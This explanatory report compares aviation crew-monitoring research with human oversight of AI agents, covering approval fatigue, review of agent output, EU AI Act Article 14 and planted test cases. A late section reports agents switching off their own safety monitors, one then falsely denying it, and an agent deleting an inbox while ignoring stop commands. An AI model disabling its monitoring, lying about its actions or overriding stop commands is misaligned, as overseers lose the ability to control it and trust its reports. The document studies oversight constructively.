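These causes need different remedies. Suppose a first officer notices 40 percent of the captain's deviations and mentions 30 percent of those, so the crew corrects 12 percent. Training that doubles the share mentioned would raise that to 24 percent, even if the first officer noticed no more than before. The same training would do little for a first officer who already speaks up but rarely monitors what the captain is doing.

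Constant correction also has drawbacks. A first officer who objects to every late callout may make the cockpit tense, and a captain who does the same may discourage the first officer from talking. But pilots cannot always tell in the moment which errors will matter.

Dismukes and Berman suggest requiring specific callouts, such as "20 knots fast", when an approach is going wrong. A specific callout tells a busy pilot what to fix, and a junior pilot may find it easier to read out a number than to criticise the captain. The three airlines did not require such callouts, and Berman never heard one during an unstable approach. Eight crews went on to land although the aircraft was still unstable at the height where the rules required a go-around.

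None of this evidence compares trained crews with untrained ones, so it is hard to tell how much CRM training has helped. Dismukes and Berman feared that the training had become "somewhat pro forma" as airlines cut costs. They also note that the training taught pilots to prioritise and share tasks, but not to manage their own attention when several tasks compete for it.

### One pilot during cruise

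Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other stays at the controls, so that long flights would need fewer pilots. The Independent's *Plans for planes to be flown with one pilot in cockpit* quotes Airbus's argument that new technology would let pilots balance work and rest better on these flights.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German research centres to study whether flying with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as flying with two. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They drew on interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments, and examined situations such as engine failures, fires and medical emergencies.

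They found no adequate substitute for cross-checking. In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion. Nobody corrected the choice until the resting pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. Software might check some predictable tasks, but not every decision a pilot makes.

A second pilot can also notice when the first is unwell or falling asleep. In a 1971 study, crew members took an average of 90 seconds to notice when a colleague simulated subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could detect as wide a range of problems as reliably as a second pilot. In one of their experiments, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

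Waking the other pilot is a slow remedy because grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness to put on an oxygen mask. The planned rest periods would also last about two and a half hours, and healthy pilots go to the toilet slightly more often than that, so the pilot on duty may need to go while the other is resting.

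These findings do not establish that flying with one pilot would be less safe. Few pilots took part in the experiments, and manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not it followed an interrupted rest period, although the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started.

They also don't measure how much the second pilot helps. The NASA observations allow a rough estimate for routine errors. If a pilot flying alone corrected no more of their own errors than pilots do now, about 63 percent of corrections would be lost. But some deviations, such as poor coordination between the pilots, would no longer occur, and many of the others happen outside cruise.

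According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), EASA wants more research and new technology before it recommends single-pilot operations. Manufacturers can still argue that future cockpits will solve these problems, since the study used current cockpits as its reference. Unions reject the idea altogether. The transport workers' federation ITF joined a pilots' campaign against it, according to its December 2026 press release *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. Both sides have interests beyond safety, since unions want to protect jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft.

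Accident data from smaller jets do not settle the question either. In its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), the FAA, the US aviation regulator, stopped allowing single pilots to fly certain Cessna jets that normally require two. When flown by one pilot, these jets had about twice the accident rate of similar Cessnas certified under different rules. But the similar Cessnas also had one pilot, so the comparison does not measure the effect of a second, and the rate was per aircraft, not per hour flown. The notice is better evidence about whether the conditions attached to single-pilot permission were followed, because the FAA found widespread violations by training providers, including incomplete training records and improper checks of pilots.

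### How a report can change a procedure

In December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. All 92 people aboard died. A United crew had made the same mistake there six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

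The FAA then set up a national reporting system. NASA began running it in 1976 because pilots might not report their errors to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within 10 days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, even if it learns of the violation another way. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

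European law has a similar principle called just culture. It protects people from punishment for actions and decisions that are consistent with their training and experience, but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

This leaves a gap in reporting, because intentional noncompliance is common and pilots have little reason to report a deviation that may not be protected. Anonymous observation, as in LOSA, and flight recordings can fill part of it. Many airlines let only a few trusted people, often including a pilots' representative, link a recording to a crew. One of them can then ask the pilots what happened without giving management their names.

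A recurring problem can lead to a redesign. In the NASA study, one airline's approach checklist made crews stop partway through and wait for the right moment to tell the flight attendants to sit down. The pilots then had to remember to return to the checklist during one of the busiest parts of the flight. Dismukes and Berman identified this design as making errors more likely, and the airline revised the checklist while the study was under way. They do not say whether pilots' reports had also prompted the change, or how much it helped. Similarly, the designers of TCAS reworded an advisory after many pilots had manoeuvred in the wrong direction in response to it.

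### Protection and accountability

Critics can object that protecting pilots who file reports lets careless ones escape the consequences. The objection has some force, since a pilot whom a controller has already caught can still file a report to avoid a penalty. The authorities then give up a punishment and may learn little new.

Punishment does little to prevent unintentional errors, though. Pilots who do not realise they are checking carelessly cannot decide to stop. The threat of a penalty may only discourage them from reporting an error afterwards, and the airline then loses the chance to fix its cause.

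Punishment makes more sense for deliberate acts, especially dishonest ones. In the Cessna case, the FAA withdrew the authority of examiners who had falsified records. Protecting them would have been hard to defend, because other people relied on those records to decide who could fly alone.

Shortcuts that most pilots take are a harder case. They may be deliberate, but punishing one pilot will not change much if another with the same training would have done the same. Dismukes and Berman think airlines should find out why a shortcut has become normal, and sometimes redesign the procedure. They also hold managers responsible for mixed messages. An airline that requires a go-around from every unstable approach, but quietly expects crews to save fuel and land on time, encourages them to continue unstable approaches.

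## How people behave when they oversee AI systems

"Human oversight" can mean approving each of an AI system's actions, or watching the system and interrupting it. It can also mean reviewing only the finished work, such as a program or a suggested diagnosis, and deciding whether to accept it.

Someone who approves an AI agent's actions gets a prompt to check each one, but may have to answer hundreds a day. Someone who watches the agent work has to notice a problem without a prompt, and early enough to stop it. Someone who reviews the actions afterward usually has more time, but the agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

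### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also enable the overseer to "remain aware" of automation bias. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

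The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 does not apply yet, because legislators postponed it in July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. It will cover systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after those dates, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Much of the recent evidence on oversight comes from ordinary coding agents, which are not among the listed uses.

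### Approving each action

The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes. The high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

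Anthropic gathered better evidence in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They worked with the agent, and partway through each session Anthropic replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. They refused about 17 percent of such commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue therefore explains only a small part of the failure, since testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session.

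An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them, so adding the human refusals would have helped very little. If the testers had caught these as often as the others, they would have stopped about 16, so the testers and the check tended to miss the same commands.

The testers were probably less careful than real users because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product. The comparison doesn't count harmless commands that auto mode blocked.

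People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private financial data. People who decided whether to approve each action let through about 40 percent of the overreach, while an automated reviewer let through about 46 percent.

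Two differences may explain why people did so much better here. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had good reason to keep looking, whereas Anthropic's testers faced one bad command among many routine ones. Whether an action is overreach also depends on what the user wanted, and the user has better information about that than the software does.

A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group let through about 60 percent of the overreach, more than either of the others. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. They may have assumed that their rules had already removed the worst actions, but the experiment did not test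 this.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes approval fatigue, in which people get used to prompts and stop examining them, as a weakness that attackers could exploit. Many users avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most individual and team users. Under auto mode, the agent returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, so people who have approved almost nothing have to start reviewing actions when something unusual is happening.

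### Watching and interrupting

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, the share was more than 40 percent for users with at least 750 sessions, and interruptions rose with experience from 5 percent to about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages).

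The Singapore Consensus takes this as a sign that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing. That is plausible, but there may be a simpler link between the two trends, because users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's text, adds that manual approval was the default, so some users may just have been adjusting the product to their preferences.

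The number of interruptions also does not measure how many errors people caught, because users may interrupt to add a detail they forgot. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, which could mean that the agent made fewer mistakes or that people watched less closely.

Watching is also getting harder as agents work for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026. That is longer than Bainbridge's limit of about half an hour for watching an uneventful process.

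Even an attentive overseer needs a control that works. A safety researcher told an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway. She noticed the problem, judged it correctly and tried to intervene. Repeated stop commands did not halt the agent, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of such failures.

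### Reviewing finished work

Reviewers tend to catch only the errors that show visible signs of failure. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks did not detect.

Participants readily found the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. Similarly, airline crews corrected wrong autopilot settings far more often than skipped verifications.

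Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several did not notice that they had stopped checking until something went wrong. One said that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Others knew that they were not checking. One of them said, "I do not think it is an awareness problem," and blamed a lack of discipline. If that is common, Article 14's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias will not achieve much on its own.

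Agents are also hard to oversee because reviewers can miss a harmful step when the result is good. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to supervise agents as they work. The evidence on how people approve and monitor AI actions suggests that this will not be easy either.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Doctors can also accept wrong advice about images they are trained to read. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

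| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got most of these cases wrong. However, the figures compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap comes from the benefit of being told the right answer.

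*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that included an unaided baseline. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline. The tenfold figure is probably an odds ratio, because a probability can rise tenfold only from a baseline of 10 percent or lower.

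Advice from an AI system can improve decisions on average while making people worse at catching the system's errors. Suppose doctors are right 70 percent of the time on their own, 90 percent with correct advice and 40 percent with wrong advice. If the system is right 90 percent of the time, the doctors' average accuracy rises to 85 percent, but when the system is wrong, it falls from 70 percent to 40.

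In this example, the system alone would be right more often than the doctor using it. Something similar seems to happen in practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well on its own. Overseers can fail by rejecting good advice as well as by accepting bad advice.

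### Studies in which people helped

People do sometimes catch a system's errors in real work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. Staff there used a computed risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. They had also heard the calls, which gave them information the score did not use.

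*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites a study in which collaborating with an agent produced better results than leaving it alone, with both real and simulated users. With the simulated users, communication problems increased the number of steps.

Another possible counterexample is a randomised trial of a chatbot that helped patients move from primary care to a specialist. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could hardly distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. This suggests that doctors did not just copy its assessments. But they may have ignored them, or the chatbot may have suggested what they would have written anyway, so the trial does not show that they would have caught a serious mistake by the chatbot.

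### Green's argument against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies call for. The policies then do harm by making flawed algorithms seem acceptable. They can also let agencies and vendors blame the person overseeing the algorithm, who had little chance of preventing the error.

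The law gives agencies a reason to add an overseer, even an ineffective one. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Washington State lets agencies use facial recognition for some high-impact decisions if a person reviews them. In both cases, adding a person can change what an agency may do, so the quality of the review matters.

Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and get public approval before it starts. He thinks no amount of human review should make an algorithm acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or is unsuited to the decision. He does not want governments to ban algorithms altogether, or to drop human oversight and trust them.

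The recent experiments support his claim that people often fail at this job, though the child-welfare study shows they do not always fail. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test. Anthropic responded to evidence that human approval was a weak safeguard by giving its agent more freedom under an automated check. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People may do better when they know the stakes are high, but Anthropic did not test this in its experiment.

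### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues accept that oversight often fails, but think it can work under four conditions. The overseer needs causal power, meaning a real ability to change what the system does or its effects. They need epistemic access, meaning they know enough to recognise a risk and what to do about it. They need self-control, which includes the ability to stay attentive. They also need fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk.

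On this account, a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they meet the first three conditions. This partly answers Green's worry about blame, because an agency could not fairly hold someone responsible for an error they had no means of recognising, although it could still do so.

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), overseers can monitor a system only if they have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and there must be something they can feasibly do in the time available.

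The four conditions help to separate the reported cases:

| Case | Could the overseer prevent the error? | Could they recognise it? | What else got in the way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw deleting an inbox | No, the stop commands failed | Yes | Nothing obvious |
| Dangerous commands in Claude Code | Yes | Probably, since the command was on screen | Declining attention, and little at stake for the testers |
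| Silent coding defects | Yes | Only with the right tests | Misplaced confidence |
| Wrong mammogram advice | Yes | Partly, depending on experience | Trust built up by correct advice |
| Wrong child-welfare scores | Yes, sometimes with a supervisor's approval | Often, from the call and other records | Nothing that stopped staff from overriding many scores |

A control that did not work was the main cause of failure only in the inbox case, yet the stop button is the most concrete requirement in Article 14. Sterz and colleagues note that Article 14 contains much less about whether overseers have fitting intentions. They also note that automation bias is only one of many psychological problems, which include exhaustion and low motivation.

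The conditions are also easier to apply after a failure than before one. Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" causal power and knowledge but don't specify how much is enough. An analyst can therefore explain any missed error by concluding that the overseer lacked sufficient knowledge or self-control, but can't use the conditions to predict the error beforehand.

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An organisation can measure something close to this by giving overseers known errors and counting how many they stop, as Anthropic did with its testers. Green wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence. But Gaube and colleagues do not show that meeting their preconditions reduces harm. They tried their planning template on four uses of AI, including hiring and medical diagnosis, and it exposed gaps. In the hiring process,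 for example, two overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

Gaube and colleagues also argue that one person cannot oversee everything. Someone who reviews a single hiring decision may be unable to see that a system treats a group unfairly, because the pattern appears only across many decisions. They therefore want other people to examine the system's overall performance and to retrain or redesign it when necessary. For systems of many interacting agents, they acknowledge that nobody may be able to oversee the work in real time, and that developers may have to build in limits before deployment.

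## Which aviation methods suit AI oversight, and where the comparison fails

Researchers have already looked to aviation for ways to improve human oversight of AI. Their evidence comes mostly from older kinds of automation, so it is more useful for identifying likely problems than for showing which remedies will work for AI.

### Published comparisons

*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, published in Communications of the ACM, defends calling AI systems "co-pilots" because a co-pilot works under the pilot's direction. It repeats Bainbridge's warnings about monitoring, sudden takeovers and lost skills, and adds one about automation bias. In 1985, for example, the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 relied on the autopilot during an engine failure and became disoriented, and the plane fell 30,000 feet before they regained control.

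The article recommends giving people active work instead of only monitoring, sometimes by having the software monitor the person, as a spelling checker does. It also suggests that developers look for automation bias in usage data and show new users examples of wrong output. It doesn't test these recommendations, and it acknowledges that human control will not always improve the result, since a machine may make some diagnoses more accurately alone. Even then, one reason for human control is that it makes clear who is accountable. Green's objection applies here, because the accountable person may have had little chance of preventing the error.

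Kahn and colleagues use accidents to argue for standards on what users must understand about a system. They report that US regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot played an apparent role. In December 2023, Tesla issued a software update for two million cars that added alerts but no training, and the regulators opened a new investigation four months later. Kahn and colleagues also compare two US missile defence systems, and describe harm from both the Army's practice, which favoured trusting the machine, and the Navy's, which favoured trusting people. These cases show that misplaced trust is widespread, but not how much a qualification standard would reduce it.

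*Flight rules for clinical AI*, by Ong, Merle and colleagues, a group of doctors and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department, makes the most specific proposals. It recommends that doctors practise regularly without AI and that students learn basic skills before they get AI tools. It also calls for minimum standards of knowledge about AI, simulator sessions in which the AI fails, and training in how each system works in practice. Hospitals could add unannounced "surprise breaks" from AI to find out whether doctors can still manage alone.

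Their best evidence of lost skill is a study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. When these doctors worked without the AI, their detection rate was 6 percentage points lower than before they started using it. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the fall. It also did not test whether regular unaided practice would have prevented the fall.

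### A worked example of approving actions

All the numbers in this example are invented. An agent asks one person to approve 10,000 actions in a month, and 100 of them are bad. Ninety of the bad actions are minor, such as editing the wrong file. The other ten are dangerous. Six would delete important data, and four would send confidential data outside the company. Each dangerous action that goes ahead wastes 200 hours of work.

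The overseer stops 81 of the 90 minor bad actions, because they are common and look odd. The ten dangerous actions are rare and look like routine commands. The overseer refuses two, approves five, and does not answer the other three, which come up overnight. The agent goes ahead after ten minutes without an answer.

The overseer stopped 83 percent of the bad actions overall, but only two of the ten dangerous ones. A manager who applied the average to the dangerous actions would expect 1.7 of them to go ahead, but eight did. Averages can mislead in the same way about pilots' responses to collision warnings. Training the overseer to catch every minor mistake would raise the average to 92 percent, but the company would lose just as much from dangerous actions.

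| Arrangement | Dangerous actions that go ahead | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| What the manager expects from the average | 1.7 | 340 |
| What happens | 8 | 1,600 |
| The agent waits if nobody answers | 5 | 1,000 |
| The company can also restore deleted data | 5, three of them reversible | 430 |
| Software also blocks some transfers of confidential data | 4, three of them reversible | 230 |

Requiring the AI to wait for an answer prevents the three overnight actions. The overseer approved the other five, three of which were deletions. The company can restore each deleted data set in 10 hours if it keeps deleted data for a week and notices the loss in time. The other two actions sent out confidential data, which can't be recalled, so an automatic stop has to block such actions before they happen. In this example, it blocks one of the two.

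Measuring the overseer's response to dangerous actions separately does not stop any of them, but it can change what the company lets the agent do. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 actions delete data or send it outside, including the ten dangerous ones. The company could have an employee do each of these tasks by hand, which takes 5 hours. Or it could let the agent ask for approval, which takes the overseer 0.1 hours but lets some dangerous actions through. If r is the share of dangerous actions that do not go ahead, then:

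expected cost of asking = 0.1 + 0.05 × (1 − r) × 200

At the average of 83 percent, asking takes 1.8 hours per action, which looks much better than doing the work by hand. At the measured 20 percent, asking takes 8.1 hours, and the company should not give these tasks to the agent. After all the changes in the table, asking takes about 1.25 hours, so the company can return the tasks to the agent. The designers of ACAS X reasoned similarly when they calculated the best advice for a pilot who might not follow it.

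Waiting for an answer also delays harmless work. If nobody answers 5 percent of the 9,900 harmless requests, and each delay wastes an hour, the company loses 495 hours to save 600. It would do better to make the agent wait only before deletions and outside transfers. That would delay about 10 harmless requests and still save the 600 hours.

A safe default is easier to provide for most software agents than for an aircraft, which cannot stop in flight. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, so the designer has to choose points where stopping is safe.

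Automatic stops work best for clear hazards. Adding an overseer helps little if the overseer and the automatic stops tend to miss the same actions, as in Anthropic's experiment.

### Planted test cases

Unlike the company in the example, a real company usually does not know how often its overseer stops dangerous actions, because such actions are rare and it may never discover the ones the overseer approved. Airports have the same problem with baggage screeners, who hardly ever see a real bomb.

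Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds prerecorded images of weapons to the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, explain that screeners who do not report the false weapon within a set time see a message saying they missed it. Screeners also get a message after finding a false weapon, or after raising an alarm when none was added. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues note that many airports use the results to measure how well screeners detect threats. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle, which is older than airport screening, to a 1964 discussion of radar operators and factory inspectors.

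Planted images also let screeners see threats more often, which may help them stay attentive. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which newly trained screeners examined five sets of X-ray images. Weapons were rare in the first three sets, common in the fourth, and rare again in the fifth. The screeners found a larger share of the weapons in the fourth set and kept some of this improvement in the fifth.

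This result supports the idea behind planted images but does not show how much they help over years of ordinary work. People who expect more weapons may also just be more willing to raise an alarm, which would mean more needless searches. Planted images also do not prevent fatigue, though even short breaks can help with it. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, cites a study in which checkpoint screeners' detection rate, measured with planted images, began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high.

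An AI company could plant known dangerous actions among an overseer's approval requests, as Anthropic did once per session in its experiment. In the worked example, 90 planted cases would raise the share of dangerous requests from one in 1,000 to about one in 100. They would also let the company measure the overseer's response rate. If the true rate is 20 percent, an estimate from the 90 planted cases would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 13 points for an estimate from the ten real cases, even if the company knew about all ten.

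The software must prevent a planted action from running even if the overseer approves it, and should then tell the overseer about the mistake. Planted actions also have to look like real ones, because the measured detection rate will be too high if overseers learn to recognise them. The tests also provide little evidence about kinds of failure that nobody has thought to plant.

### Differences between pilots and overseers

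Pilots need a licence and regular practice. According to Ong and colleagues, European rules require 48 hours of simulator training every three years. Many people who oversee AI agents have no comparable training. Companies could train them with simulated failures, as airlines do, but an agent's failures may change with each new model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model made for long tasks failed in ways its earlier tests had not covered.

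Aviation training also misses some failures, so the difference is partly one of degree. The pilots on the first 737 MAX to crash had no instructions for an MCAS malfunction. But airlines fly the same types of aircraft for decades, which gives them time to add new failures to the training. An AI overseer may get a new model before anyone has learned much about the old one.

Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, whereas an overseer may lose nothing personally when an agent makes a mistake. Sometimes an overseer has a reason to accept a bad decision. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. Accepting the AI's output could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but a doctor who overrides it has to document the decision, reassure the patient, and risk harming them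 if the AI was right.

Sharing the danger is not enough to make people follow procedure, since airline crews deliberately deviate on about half of their flights. It is also not essential, since aviation relies on air traffic controllers, who are safe on the ground. Employers can reduce the bias towards accepting AI output, for example by requiring the same explanation for accepting a high-stakes recommendation as for rejecting it. That would take more time, and people might start writing the explanations without thinking.

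### Differences between autopilots and agents

An autopilot has a limited task. In *AI in medicine vs. aviation*, Lazarus (2026) responds to a doctor who was impressed by an automatic landing in near-zero visibility and compared it with the use of AI in healthcare. The landing system deserves the doctor's trust partly because pilots may use it only within the limits set in its approval, such as a maximum crosswind. Ong and colleagues consider it an open question whether developers can build comparable limits into generative AI, which can give a wrong answer confidently, with no sign of the error.

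Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, independently of the others. The chance of at least one harmful action is 0.5 percent in a task of 50 actions, but 39 percent in a task of 5,000. An overseer who was comfortable with short tasks may not notice how much the risk has grown, because each action is as safe as before.

Companies can limit an agent from outside by restricting which files it can change, how much it can spend and how long it can run. When pilots no longer understand what the automation is doing, they reduce the level of automation step by step until they do. An overseer could similarly withdraw an agent's permissions one at a time. OpenAI paused access to its long-running model, then restored limited access after adding monitoring of whole sequences of actions and giving users more control. Every limit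 makes the agent somewhat less useful, so companies will be tempted to loosen the limits after a long period without trouble, much as crews come to shorten a check.

Agents may also know more than their overseers. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems. An overseer who overrules such a system may make the decision worse. By contrast, a pilot who doubts the autopilot can usually compare the aircraft's altitude and speed with the flight plan.

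When an advisory from the collision-avoidance system TCAS conflicts with a controller's instruction, ICAO requires pilots to follow the advisory. But TCAS performs one narrow task that engineers could test thoroughly. Nobody can list all the decisions on which people should defer to a general-purpose agent.

An overseer need not be more expert than the AI to be useful, because some decisions depend on what people want or permit, as in Yan's experiment on overreach. It makes sense to give overseers these decisions and to check technical correctness with methods such as tests or formal proofs. However, some harmful actions will look both permitted and technically correct, and neither approach will catch them reliably.

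### Agents that weaken their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened the systems monitoring them during internal coding work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. One switched off alerts to the company's security team, treating an earlier, unrelated instruction as a reason to do so. The other removed a monitor while moving a program, then falsely told the user it had not.

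OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, with the agents only pursuing their tasks too stubbornly. It did not yet have a satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

This seems to have been new, at least in public reports. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), a catalogue by an independent evaluator, included 25 incidents involving both overreach and deception. As of June, it listed no incident in which an agent took effective steps to disable a monitor, so routine monitoring could have caught all 25.

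An autopilot does not rewrite the systems that supervise it, but automation can lose a safeguard as a side effect of another change, as happened with the autothrottle on Asiana flight 214. An AI agent should have no permission to change its monitor, whether or not it intends to avoid monitoring. The monitor could also send a regular signal to a separate system, which would stop the agent if the signal stopped. OpenAI says it is working to make monitoring harder for its models to disable.

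Separating the monitor from the agent does not fully solve the problem. Agents that write software may have to work on monitoring code, and someone has to decide when to allow this. A capable agent might also find a way around its restrictions that the designers missed. Engineers usually estimate equipment failure rates from tests and past use, but an agent may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

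The false denial is an even weaker match for aviation. A faulty sensor can mislead pilots, as happened on the 737 MAX, but it does not answer a direct question with a plausible falsehood. An overseer should therefore check whether monitoring is on without relying on the agent. The same caution applies to incident reporting, which works in aviation because pilots have reasons to describe their own mistakes honestly. Records that the agent cannot alter are better evidence than its own account.

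### How aviation regulates machine learning

Aviation regulators have to decide how pilots and controllers should work with machine learning in their own industry. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), written at EUROCONTROL, summarises the categories that the European regulator EASA uses:

| Category | What the AI system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
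| 1A | Supports the person with machine learning | Makes the decisions |
| 1B | Acts as a cognitive assistant | Makes the decisions |
| 2A, cooperation | Completes tasks that the person requests | Directs the system |
| 2B, collaboration | Takes initiative, carries out tasks and can negotiate | Works alongside the system |
| 3A | Runs the operation | Watches and can intervene |
| 3B | Runs the operation | Cannot intervene |

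The paper says the main change from today's cockpits comes between levels 2A and 2B, when the system starts to take initiative. Many AI agents already do this. A coding agent that asks for approval at important steps resembles level 2B, and one that works on its own while a person watches resembles level 3A.

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, in response to the section of the EU AI Act that includes Article 14. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the rules cover levels 1 and 2, with guidance on human factors and on how to show that a system works as intended. They form a general framework, which EASA planned to apply to the rules for particular parts of aviation through a second proposal in 2026 (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). A paper EASA presented in September 2026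 did not list that second proposal among the agency's recent work.

In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends to level 3, including operations where the person is remote or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The consultation closed in August. These are proposals and guidance, so they show what EASA intends to ask of manufacturers rather than what has worked.

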